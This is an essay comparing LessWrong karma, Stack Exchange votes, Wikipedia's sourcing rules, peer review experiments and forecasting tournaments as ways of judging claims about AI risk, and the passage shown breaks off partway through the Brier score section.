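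The researchers then used the model to estimate each answer's quality without the effects of position and earlier votes, and ranked the answers again. To test the original and new rankings, they had GPT-4o, a now outdated OpenAI model, rate how helpful each answer was. The table shows roughly how often each ranking put a pair of answers in the same order as GPT-4o. Guessing would score 50%. I converted these figures from the paper's rank correlations.

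| Site | Ranking by score | Adjusted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| React (programming) | 54% | 59% |
| Ask Ubuntu | 53% | 59% |
| MathOverflow | 55% | 57% |
| Politics | 54% | 63% |
| Philosophy | 57% | 58% |

The ranking by score was barely better than guessing, even on the programming sites. This could be because votes are a poor guide to quality or because GPT-4o judged quality badly, and its ratings of research mathematics are especially doubtful. GPT-4o also saw the comments on each answer, and the commenters had probably seen the score. The adjustment helped most on the politics site, which suggests that position and earlier votes distorted the ranking more there. It made almost no difference on the philosophy site.

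MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, is in some ways closer to LessWrong because its members use their real names and few people can check an answer quickly. Tausczik and Pennebaker studied 3,470 of its users in 2011. *Trust me, I have a Ph.D* (2020) reports that they found votes rose with status outside the site, which they measured by the number of papers a person had published. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) reports that this status was related to votes independently of a person's reputation on the site. As with badges, these correlations can't show whether readers were responding to the name or to better answers.

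MathOverflow also asks for questions with a clear answer, and Stack Overflow long aimed for a "single right answer". A question about the probability of human extinction from AI would have suited neither site. But on February 19, 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) opened an experiment with opinion-based questions to all its users. Researchers can now compare how reputation and position affect votes on opinions and on code, with the same users, badges and page design. If the effects are much larger for opinions, they are probably also larger on LessWrong than the figures from Math and Super User suggest.

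## Wikipedia: agreement through sourcing rules instead of scores

Wikipedia has no upvotes and shows no scores beside claims. Its editors also disagree, and they have a harder problem than forum users because they all share one text. A LessWrong thread can hold a claim and its rebuttal side by side for years, but Wikipedia editors have to choose a single wording for an article's opening paragraph.

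*Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Steinsson, 2023) describes the three rules that editors use to choose an article's content. The neutral point of view rule requires an article to represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, fairly and in proportion to their support in those sources. Editors call this proportion due weight, and it does not depend on what they themselves think of a view. The rule against original research stops editors from adding arguments that no reliable source has published. The verifiability rule requires that readers be able to check where each piece of information came from.

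Under these rules, journals, publishers and newspapers decide much of what an article can say. Someone who works out a new and correct objection to an argument about AI risk can post it on LessWrong and collect votes the same evening. If they add it to Wikipedia, another editor can delete it straight away, and the rules support the deletion until a reliable source publishes the objection.

### How editors settle a dispute

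Most disputes start when one editor changes an article and another undoes the change. If they keep undoing each other's edits, which Wikipedians call an edit war, the article returns to its earlier wording while they argue on its talk page, the discussion page every article has. Editors who can't agree there can ask for help on noticeboards read by people who don't work on that article, or open a request for comment, which asks the wider community for its views. The editor who closes such a discussion is supposed to weigh the arguments as well as count how many editors support each side.

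According to Steinsson, consensus usually takes two-thirds of the votes, and those votes must show some knowledge of the rules and of earlier decisions. Suppose eight of twelve editors want to add a sentence, but three of the eight say only that they like it. A forum would count all eight votes, exactly two-thirds of the total. If Wikipedia's closing editor sets those three aside, support falls to five out of nine, or 56%, and the old text stays.

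On the English edition, about a thousand administrators can block people for bad behaviour, and an Arbitration Committee of 13 to 18 members handles the worst conflicts. Neither group is meant to rule on what an article should say.

Reputation still matters on Wikipedia, even without a karma total. Editors elect administrators, who generally need 75% support, and candidates with a short or quarrelsome record rarely get it. Editors cast these votes in a public discussion, so they can see how others voted, as on a forum that shows its scores. But they elect arbitrators by secret ballot, which makes it harder for voters to follow each other.

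### How Wikipedia turned against fringe claims

The neutrality rule is ambiguous. Wikipedia's early editors took being fair about homeopathy to mean reporting what its advocates say and then what its critics say. By 2020, the article's first line called homeopathy "a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine". Steinsson investigated how widespread this change was and what had caused it.

The study covers 63 articles on topics that public debate has linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories, extremism and other fringe ideas, in areas including health, climate, race, religion and international relations. Steinsson read a stable version of each article's opening section, the part that most people read and that editors fight over most, at the end of each year between 2001 and 2020. Each version went into one of five categories:

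| Category | How the opening treats the fringe view |
|---|---|
| Fringe normalization | Presents it as legitimate, with no criticism |
| Teach the controversy | Presents an open dispute: A says X, B says Y |
| False balance | Stresses the critics' expertise ("some scientists say") but lets supporters reply |
| Identification of the fringe view | Stresses that the critics are the overwhelming majority ("scientific consensus") but still gives supporters space |
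| Proactive fringe-busting | States the critics' position as fact and gives supporters no space |

The articles moved down this list over time, and none moved up it. Newer articles tended to start lower down than older ones had.

To explain the shift, Steinsson read the archives of talk pages, noticeboards and disciplinary cases, and sorted the editors into a pro-fringe and an anti-fringe camp. The anti-fringe camp won important disputes early. The Arbitration Committee ruled on edit wars over climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006. It mainly sanctioned prolific pro-fringe editors, though it also punished some of their opponents. Experienced editors, many from the anti-fringe camp, then wrote guidelines on reliable sources (2005), fringe theories (2007) and medical sources (2008). In 2017 editors voted to stop using the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, as a source for statements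 of fact. They did the same for 38 more sources over the next four years.

Editors had argued about such sources for about a decade without banning them. Steinsson argues that this changed in 2017 because many of the people who had blocked earlier bans were gone. Suppose a ban needs two-thirds support, and 60 editors favor it while 40 oppose it. The ban fails. If ten of the opponents then leave Wikipedia, 60 of the remaining 90 editors favor the ban, so it can pass without anyone changing their mind.

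Each defeat also made the next one more likely. Three editors can each undo an opponent's change once, but the opponent has to restore it three times, and administrators punish frequent reverting. New editors find Wikipedia's rules hard to learn, so veterans have a large advantage, and more and more of the veterans came from one camp. The choice of sources also favored that camp. If the *New York Times* calls a claim a conspiracy theory and the *New York Post* disagrees, editors who may cite both have to report a dispute. Once editors decide that the *Post* is unreliable, they can call the claim a conspiracy theory without mentioning a dispute.

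Some of the losing editors kept fighting, broke the rules and got banned. Others adapted, for example by insisting that articles also state the *Times*'s criticism of left-wing politicians as fact. The rest left or wrote much less. One who had made about 65,000 edits complained of unequal treatment by administrators and of being outnumbered on contested pages. Another, who had made 27,000 edits and run a newsletter for conservative editors, retired in 2012, returned briefly in 2018 and retired again.

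### Did the losers' departure cause the change?

Steinsson considers several other explanations. Donald Trump's election and the Brexit vote in 2016 came too late to explain a change that was already well under way. Many members of both camps voted the same way for years, which counts against the idea that editors changed their opinions. News coverage and science did change on some topics, but not always in the same direction. Newcomers usually had to adopt the veterans' habits or leave, so a takeover by editors with new ideas is also unlikely.

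The best evidence that departures mattered comes from outside the 63 articles. Steinsson sampled hotly contested votes on how to apply the neutrality rule to fringe topics and checked what later happened to each voter. Voters on the pro-fringe side were more likely to have left, become less active or been banned. Steinsson argues that the raw numbers understate that side's loss, because many of the pro-fringe editors who left had been prolific, while many of the editors who left from the other side had not.

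This shows that the losing side shrank faster, but not that losing made people leave. Someone who joins Wikipedia mainly to defend one cause may lose interest sooner than someone who edits on many topics, whichever side wins. The farewell messages support Steinsson's account, since retiring pro-fringe editors often complained of bias and said it was pointless to keep fighting. But people who quit after a quarrel have a reason to blame the other side. Steinsson suggests interviewing editors and running an automated analysis of many more articles.

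The choice of topics also makes the study harder to apply to AI risk. Steinsson chose topics that people associate with fringe ideas, so the list probably leaves out ideas that editors once dismissed and that later proved right. The study is therefore good evidence that Wikipedia became tougher on bad claims, but it can't show how many good claims editors also rejected.

The pro-fringe camp also mixes people who were more supportive of conspiracy theories, pseudoscience or conservatism, and the opposing camp is liberal as well as pro-science. The process Steinsson describes would remove a homeopath and a conservative in the same way, although only the homeopath is wrong about medicine. It favours whichever side wins early and has more experienced members. On homeopathy and climate change, that side also had the evidence. On a forum about AI risk, either believers in catastrophe or sceptics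 could win early, and nothing in the process would ensure that the better-supported side won.

### The same rules with different results

How well Wikipedia's sourcing rules work depends heavily on who applies them. The Croatian edition has the same core rules as the English one, yet Steinsson describes it as lending credence to anti-LGBT rhetoric and false history. In October 2013 the Daily Dot, an online newspaper, ran a report headlined "How Pro-Fascist Ideologues Are Rewriting Croatia's History". A sourcing rule can't prevent this if the people who decide which sources are reliable all belong to one camp.

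*Templates and sovereignty* examines five language editions of Wikipedia and argues that a relatively small group of users created many of the most important rules while claiming to express the community's consensus. They did this partly through templates, the standard notices that editors paste onto pages. Because a template looks like official documentation, people can mistake one person's judgement for the community's.

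Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales and wrote its neutrality rule, has become one of the site's harshest critics. Sanger meant the rule to let in a broad range of views and has condemned how editors came to interpret it. Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, a set of reforms Sanger proposes, begins by demanding an end to decisions by consensus, which it calls an "institutional fiction" that hides legitimate dissent.

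The finished article hides dissent. If eight editors outvote four, the article looks the same as if all twelve had agreed, whereas a LessWrong comment with +30 karma and −25 agreement clearly has opponents. But anyone can open the talk page to read what the four said under their usernames, and can look up almost every edit they have made. On LessWrong, readers can see that people disagreed with a comment, but often not who they were or why.

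Disagreement among editors may also be good for articles. Steinsson cites two large statistical studies, *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019) by Shi, Teplitskiy, Duede and Evans, and *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd* (2021) by Greenstein, Gu and Zhu. Both indicate that editors with opposed political views tend to produce moderate results when they work together. Some rating systems now look for agreement between opposing camps for a similar reason.

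A moderate article isn't always accurate, however. One halfway between a homeopath's view and a doctor's would fall into Steinsson's false-balance category. A mixed group seems more valuable when the truth is unknown, as with the chance of an AI catastrophe, because neither side can yet show that the other is wrong. If one side leaves, the article loses the people most likely to notice when the other overstates its case.

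### Wikipedia's article on AI risk

In May 2018 an editor tagged Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* as reading like a personal essay or an original argument. Its opening did argue, in Wikipedia's own voice, that humans dominate other species because of the human brain's distinctive abilities, so a machine with greater abilities might be hard to control. By May 2023, editors had attributed nearly the same argument to a group of people, introducing it with the words "The existential risk ('x-risk') school argues as follows". By October 2026 they had moved the argument out of the opening and introduced it further down as "one argument" for taking the risk seriously.

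On homeopathy, editors made the opposite change, from attributing views to stating a conclusion. The difference fits the neutrality rule, because reliable sources largely agree about homeopathy but are split on AI risk.

The article's definition of the risk changed too. The oldest of these versions described the hypothesis that advanced AI "could someday" cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. In 2023 the wording was "could", and by October 2026 it was "will". This affects who counts as a believer. The article reports a 2022 survey of experts whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 5–10%. Someone with that estimate would agree that AI could cause extinction but disagree that it will.

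The October 2026 version opens by reporting that many researchers expect a superintelligent machine to resist being switched off, then gives the contrary view of sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In Steinsson's scheme this is "teach the controversy", the approach editors have given up for homeopathy. But the scheme assumes that one side is fringe, and the opening treats neither side as fringe.

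### What happens to claims from forums

None of the article's first 180 references is to LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum. Editors cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014) fifteen times under a single reference. The article's history of the idea goes straight from a magazine essay published in 2000 to Bostrom's book, skipping the years when LessWrong users were already arguing about the subject.

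People who write on the forums can still be cited in the article if they also publish elsewhere. The references include a 2008 book chapter, a 2011 conference paper and a 2023 *Time* essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, though the article's text never names Yudkowsky. The *Time* essay, which called for a shutdown of advanced AI development, did very well in LessWrong's 2023 Review. The detailed rebuttal of Yudkowsky that ranked far below it was publicly available but published only on LessWrong, and it does not appear in the article.

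Editors accept some self-published sources. They cite the economist Robin Hanson's blog for an argument against a sudden leap in AI abilities, and the blog of Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, on how dangerous systems might arise. They also cite Anthropic's web pages and *AI 2027*, a forecast published on its own website. Hanson and Bengio had established reputations elsewhere, so the author's name still seems to help a claim get accepted, as it does on a forum. An unknown writer with an equally good argument would probably have to wait for someone better known to repeat it.

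A belief that has spread on a forum can reach Wikipedia as soon as a journalist reports that somebody holds it. On September 9, 2026, the BBC reported that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had earlier earned a reputation on LessWrong, saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within ten years. An editor consulted the report for the Wikipedia article the same day. The report is good evidence that Hubinger gave this estimate, but not that the estimate is right.

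At least 19 of the first 180 references date from September 2026, 17 of them from news outlets. That month a researcher's resignation from Anthropic put AI risk in the headlines. News coverage can quickly fill an article with recent events, which may give them more weight than they will deserve in five years.

The sourcing rules apply to sceptics too. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* (2022) opens with a piece on Maciej Cegłowski's blog and then lists a podcast interview and a conference talk by Ben Garfinkel. The text of the Wikipedia article names neither of them. It does name Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said in September 2026 that there was "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. The BBC covered Huang, although he sells the chips that AI companies depend on and offered a flat denial, whereas Garfinkel spent a whole talk on how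 sure people should be of the arguments. Editors who want the strongest case against AI risk therefore have to find it in sources that meet the rules, and those sources may cover famous sceptics more than careful ones.

A good source also doesn't guarantee a correct sentence. The article describes a 2026 paper in the journal *AI and Ethics* as a "meta-analysis" that found frequent speculation in peer-reviewed work on AI risk. A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of many studies. The paper's title calls it an "integrative narrative review", which relies much more on the reviewers' reading of the studies. Anyone who follows the reference can spot the mistake and correct the article without any votes.

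### Two ways to be wrong

A sourcing rule can keep out a correct claim because outside institutions haven't taken it up. The claim that AI risk is important may have been an example. David Krueger's remark that most academics until quite recently dismissed alignment as "very fringe" implies that an editor around 2010 could have applied the guideline on fringe theories to the whole subject, in good faith and with sources. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is still unknown, but it is now respectable to think the possibility deserves serious study. LessWrong's users could discuss AI risk at length during those years because they needed only each other's approval.

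That freedom also lets a forum promote a wrong claim that its members like. If most voters share a mistaken assumption about how future AI will behave, an argument built on it can collect hundreds of points without anyone having to find an outside publication that accepts the assumption, whereas on Wikipedia someone would eventually ask for one.

The two kinds of mistake are also corrected differently. A Wikipedia editor can add a neglected claim within hours of a newspaper or journal taking it up, so the delay is mostly in waiting for that coverage. But if the claim is about a danger that might arrive in two years, a correction that has to wait three years for a journal would be useless. Forum users can notice the danger early, but an old post keeps its karma after readers have found a flaw in it, and a newcomer may see the score before the correction.

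LessWrong and Wikipedia aren't independent enough to check one against the other without some care. Someone who finds the same claim on both may count this as two confirmations, but there is only one if the Wikipedia sentence rests on an interview with a researcher who formed the opinion on LessWrong. Readers can find this out by following Wikipedia's reference back to the claim's origin, but few are likely to do so.

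Researchers could directly compare LessWrong's scores with Wikipedia's sourcing rule by using predictions whose outcomes are now known. They could take predictions about AI that scored well on LessWrong in, say, 2016, look up when Wikipedia's editors first included each one, and see which came true. The sourcing rule was too strict for this subject if most of the predictions that editors left out for years turned out to be right, but it kept many errors out of Wikipedia if most were wrong.

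## Peer review: famous authors, blind reviewing and reviewers who see each other's scores

Wikipedia's editors leave much of the judging to journals and conferences, where a few experts read each paper before an editor or committee decides whether to publish it. A computer-science conference typically assigns three or four reviewers to each paper. Unlike forum voters, they write down their first opinion before seeing anyone else's. They then read each other's reviews and the authors' reply, discuss the paper, and may change their scores.

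In single-blind reviewing, reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind reviewing, neither side knows who the other is. "Open review" covers several practices, such as publishing the reviews or telling authors who wrote them.

The machine-learning conference ICLR combines double-blind and open review. On the website OpenReview, anyone can read its anonymous papers with their reviews and discussion, and outsiders can comment. ICLR reveals the authors' names after the process ends, even on rejected papers. NeurIPS is more private. In 2021 only the assigned reviewers and organisers could see a submission, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). NeurIPS later published the reviews of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only if the authors agreed.

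### The same paper under different names

WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, had always let reviewers see authors' names. For the 2017 meeting, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin randomly split the 242 reviewers into two equal groups (*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, 2017). Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and employers and two who couldn't.

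The researchers then compared papers that the blind reviewers had rated equally good, and estimated how much having certain kinds of author raised the odds of a positive review from someone who could see the names. The last column of the table shows what this means for a paper that would otherwise have a 20% chance of a positive review.

| Authors | Odds multiplied by | 95% range | A 20% chance becomes |
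|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 | 34% |
| A famous author | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 | 29% |
| A top-50 university | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 | 28% |
| At least one woman | 0.78 | 0.55 to 1.11 | 16% |

The result for women was not statistically significant. Tomkins and colleagues combined it with earlier studies and found a significant overall disadvantage for women, but some of those studies weren't experiments. Reviewers did not significantly favour authors from their own country.

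The other three results are probably too high, because they were adjusted for quality using blind ratings, and two blind reviewers' ratings of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers on average, then among papers with the same mediocre blind rating, theirs will more often be good papers that got unlucky reviews. A second pair of reviewers would tend to like those papers more, whether or not they could see the names.

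Reviewers also chose which papers they wanted to review. Those who could see names asked for fewer (19.9 on average, compared with 24.9 for the others) and leaned towards papers from top universities and companies. Some may have picked a paper because they already liked the author's work. But they still read copies without names, which may have weakened the effect.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided having to measure quality by using a single paper, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, his former student. Smith had over 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, according to the news story *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*. The team invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper for a real finance journal, showing them Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

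| Author shown | Reviewers recommending rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua | 65% |

Compared with reviewers who saw no author name, 25 fewer in every 100 recommended rejection when they saw the name of Smith, the laureate, and 17 more did when they saw the name of Inoua, the newcomer. Hiding the names would therefore have removed both Smith's advantage and Inoua's disadvantage.

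These effects are large, but they come from one paper and one pair of names, and readers may see differences between the two names other than fame. More people agreed to review the paper when they saw Smith's name, so the three groups of reviewers may not have been alike. The calculations were the same whichever name was on the paper, though it can be reasonable to trust a laureate's calculations without checking them all.

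Weaker signs of status seem to matter less. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports weak evidence of bias from an experiment in which 4,147 scientists rated abstracts from authors in higher- and lower-status countries and universities. Tomkins and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single- or double-blind reviewing. Authors at the best and worst institutions did about equally well either way, while those in the middle did better when reviewers could see who they were.

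A LessWrong username is more like Smith's name than a university's, because regular readers associate it with a particular person's record. But some voters have never heard of the author, so the effect on a post's score may be smaller than the one Huber and colleagues found.

Double-blind reviewing works only if reviewers can't guess who wrote the paper. Tomkins and colleagues mention a program that identified 40–50% of authors from the text alone, and 80% of those who had published at least 100 papers. Many authors also put early versions online under their own names, which ICLR allows. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind reviewing in 2011, partly because anonymity was hard to maintain. If an alignment researcher announces a result on LessWrong and then submits it to a conference, reviewers who read the site can tell who wrote the paper.

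### Whether the first speaker sways the others

The first reviewer to speak in a discussion of a paper might sway the others, as early voters do in an information cascade. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested this at ICML 2020, another large machine-learning conference, in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*. They selected 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and had divided their reviewers. For a random 755 of these, they asked the reviewer who had given the highest score to start the discussion, then asked the reviewer who had given the lowest score to join in. For the other 789, they asked the lowest scorer first.

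This changed who spoke first. The reviewer who started the discussion had initially given the paper an average of 4.03 out of 6 when the researchers had asked the most favourable reviewer to start, and 2.76 when they had asked the most critical. ICML accepted 21% of papers in the favourable group and 25% in the critical group. That is the opposite of what we would expect if reviewers follow the first speaker, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Average scores rose by 0.01 in both groups.

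The researchers found no evidence of herding, and the experiment was big enough to rule out a large effect. The 95% range for the difference in acceptance runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher in the favourable group. The requests changed who started in only about 44% of discussions, so the benefit of a favourable first speaker could be more than 1 point, but is probably not much more than 2.

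However, all the reviewers had committed to a score and could read each other's reviews before the discussion began, so the first message added little. Someone who opens a LessWrong comment and sees +40 hasn't yet formed an opinion. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about that reader, though it fits the idea that writing down an opinion first protects people from being swayed.

Seeing other people's scores seems to affect reviewers. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues that showed reviewers fake scores from other people. Reviewers changed their own scores 47% of the time. They lowered 64% of initially high scores but raised only 24% of initially low ones. By contrast, on the news site where researchers planted random votes, upvotes had the lasting effect and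 readers corrected downvotes. Expert reviewers may worry more about missing a flaw than about being too harsh.

*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found a similar pattern in real reviews from 2024 and 2025. After a reviewer's own initial score, the other reviewers' scores best predicted how that score changed. But the reviewers had all read the same reply from the authors, which could have convinced each of them independently.

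Discussion can make a group agree without bringing it closer to what other groups would decide. Rastogi and colleagues cite three experiments in which several panels discussed the same grant applications. The panels agreed with each other less after discussion than individual reviewers had beforehand, so a panel that becomes unanimous through discussion can be less reliable than it looks.

### Senior reviewers with and without their names

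Rastogi and colleagues ran an experiment at UAI 2022, a conference on uncertainty in AI. They randomly split the papers and reviewers into two halves. Reviewers in one half could see who else was reviewing the same paper, and those in the other half couldn't. Authors' names were hidden in both halves.

The researchers measured influence by which reviewer's initial score was closest to the final decision. For an accepted paper, that was the reviewer who gave the highest initial score, and for a rejected paper, the lowest. They compared professors and professional researchers with students and postdocs on the 484 papers that had at least one reviewer of each kind, 242 in each half.

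| Closest to the decision | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Only senior reviewers | 50% | 40% |
| Only junior reviewers | 25% | 29% |
| Both | 25% | 31% |

Senior reviewers apparently had more influence when people knew who they were (p = 0.04). The evidence is modest because the researchers tested several questions, and one such result can occur by chance. Seniors also happened to make up 63% of the reviewers assigned to papers in the half where names were visible and 60% in the other half, which would explain some of the difference in influence.

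Hiding reviewers' names made no significant difference to politeness, the acceptance rate, or how comfortable reviewers said they felt giving their opinions. Reviewers posted slightly more when their names were hidden, 0.53 messages per paper against 0.46 (p = 0.051). Almost all the extra messages came from senior reviewers, though the usual worry is that visible names silence junior ones.

In a survey, 12 of 167 people said they had experienced dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see each other's names. Two said that well-known researchers had used their standing to give their own reviews more weight. According to another comment, famous reviewers sometimes reveal who they are in anonymous discussions to get their way.

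### Two committees, one paper

Peer review would be unreliable even without social influence. In 2014, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

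Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as big. The reviewers didn't know about it. The results for 882 papers were:

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 203 (23%) |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 580 |

The committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If they had each accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). They disagreed less often than that, so their decisions were not purely random. A paper accepted by one committee had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about 15% for a paper the first had rejected.

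The two committees agreed least about the highest honours. One picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. On 24 papers, each committee's reviewers were unanimous, yet the two committees reached opposite decisions. Three or four experts who agree can easily all be wrong, or can all share a taste that three or four others would not.

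Some of the disagreement is less serious than it sounds. In 48% of the answers to a follow-up survey about split papers, the chair said that the paper was borderline. Some authors also put more effort into answering whichever committee seemed friendlier, which may have contributed to the different decisions. But in other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

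Cortes and Lawrence explain the inconsistency by splitting each score into three parts:

score = quality all reviewers see + reviewer's general generosity + reviewer's own view of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

Even this may be optimistic. If half of the variation in scores were common to all reviewers, the average scores from two committees of three should have a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which fits a common share of about 29%. Reviewers on the same committee may have talked each other into similar scores, which would make the common share look larger than it is.

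Agreement would not prove that the committees were right, either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if both committees picked papers by counting references, they would agree perfectly and choose badly. Seven years later, reviewers' scores for accepted papers had essentially no correlation (0.05) with the papers' citation counts, though scores did predict citations among rejected papers. Reviewers were apparently better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. However, citations are a poor measure of quality, and scores predict less when they span a narrow range.

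### How well safety researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement among experienced AI safety researchers, who compared proposals for safety research, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team kept only the judgements that researchers said they held with strong confidence. On the 92 remaining pairs of proposals, the team estimates that a human expert would agree with the other experts' choice 77% of the time. The AI model Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%.

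The researchers would probably agree less often about a typical pair, because the team had filtered out the judgements people were unsure of. Discussion may also have raised agreement, if participants persuaded each other. But a LessWrong reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that participants had only about ten minutes per proposal, and they might agree more after careful study.

A proposal can also be good even if most experts prefer another. Nobody had carried out the proposed research, so the 77% measures how much experts agree, not whether the work they prefer would make AI safer. If specialists disagree on nearly a quarter of the pairs they find clear, readers of a forum where everyone upvotes the same proposal have reason to wonder whether the voters judged it independently.

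### Leaks, AI-written papers and the return of names

On November 27, 2025, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing. Somebody had collected the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's total, and spread them online. One commenter publicly named reviewers on 600 papers. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR froze the discussions, gave every paper a new area chair, and restored all reviews and scores to their state before the discussions began. Reviewers who criticise a paper evidently have good reason to want anonymity, as do LessWrong users who downvote a well-known researcher.

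Conferences are also receiving far more papers, many of them written with AI. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the leading theoretical computer science conference STOC, reports that ICLR received about 20,000 submissions for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. It also raises the concern that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the solutions.

STOC used double-blind reviewing for its previous meeting, but for 2027 it requires authors to put their names on their papers and posts every submission publicly. The reviews stay confidential. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it. Each paper needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains it, and under the STOC video instructions, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Even with these rules, STOC's public list contains 1,665 papers,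 up from the old level of about 800.

The organisers argue that authors should stand behind their work, and that names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. These aims are reasonable, but the experiments at WSDM and with Smith's paper suggest that names will also help famous authors. STOC has to decide which proofs are important as well as which are correct, and reputation has more room to influence reviewers' judgements of importance. ICLR makes authors stand behind their work without this risk, because it reveals their names only after the reviewers have finished.

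ICLR also uses track records to limit submissions. Its 2027 rules let each author submit only one paper with no author who qualifies as a reviewer, within a general limit of 20 papers. Papers without a qualified author made up about 20% of submissions in 2026. A quarter of them failed the initial checks, and the rest were accepted about half as often as papers with an author on the reviewing committee. But ICLR says that many were excellent. Under the new rules, an outsider with two good papers must hold one back or find a qualified co-author.

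FOCS, the other main theory conference, is considering changes too. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio invite opinions until January 4, 2027, but warn people not to expect their answers to stay anonymous. This may discourage students from saying that they dislike a senior colleague's plan.

### Forum posts against refereed papers

People in AI safety who publish on forums mainly defend them as faster and more open to unusual subjects than peer review. The delays Marius Hobbhahn complained about matter more in a field where new models appear constantly. Double-blind reviewing hides an author's name but not the subject, so it could not have protected a paper about human extinction when, as David Krueger recalled, most academics dismissed alignment.

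Forum readers can also catch mistakes quickly. Under the LessWrong post *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a commenter objected to a chart that listed a paper as memorised by Claude Haiku 4.5. The model came out in October 2025 and the paper in December. Anyone reading the post could see the objection, whereas NeurIPS would have published such an objection to a rejected paper only if the authors agreed.

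Critics worry that nobody has to check a forum post. If the AI safety community's institutions reinforce one another, as Ahmed and colleagues argued, approval on a forum may add little to what its members already believe. Peer review requires at least a few people to read a paper and give reasons for their judgement, even if they dislike the conclusion, while a sceptical post that falls to −5 on LessWrong may never get three careful readers.

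ICLR's organisers also argue that peer review helps outsiders who can't judge the research themselves. The NeurIPS experiments weaken this argument, since a different committee would have rejected half of the accepted papers. Passing review also doesn't mean that anyone has repeated the work, and Navaie's pilot study suggests that replication is rare in alignment research.

Karma is not obviously much worse by this standard. Its correlation with later Review votes was 0.36 on LessWrong and 0.47 on the EA Forum, compared with 0.55 between the two NeurIPS committees in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. The comparison is loose, because the forum figures cover selected posts and a post's karma could influence the later voters, while the NeurIPS committees worked separately.

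Forums could produce more consistent scores than conferences because they have more readers. Even if only 29% of the variation in scores is common to all reviewers, the average scores from two separate groups of 30 would have a correlation of about 0.92. But this requires 30 people to read the whole post and score it before seeing what anyone else thought. LessWrong has enough readers to do this for its most important posts, but it shows them the author's name and the current score first.

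## Forecasting tournaments on AI risk: what happens when forecasts are scored

A LessWrong user can write that advanced AI is "quite likely" to end in disaster and receive karma from readers who each understand the phrase differently. In a forecasting tournament, participants instead give a probability for a precisely defined event, write down their reasons, and later receive a score or payment that depends on what happened.

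Asking for a number already clears up some confusion. Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told the *New York Times* she was optimistic about the danger from AI, then put the chance at about 15%. The skilled forecasters in one tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, about a fortieth of Khan's figure.

### A score that rewards honesty

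Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, people get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that a US government tournament on world events used the original version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for each possible outcome. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

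Suppose Mia thinks there is a 70% chance that a company will release a certain AI model this year, and says so. If the company does, her score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. If it doesn't, her score is (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.3)² = 0.98. On average she can expect 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If she says 90% to sound more confident, her expected score gets worse, rising to 0.50. In general, someone who believes q and reports p can expect:

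score = 2q(1 − q) + 2(p − q)²

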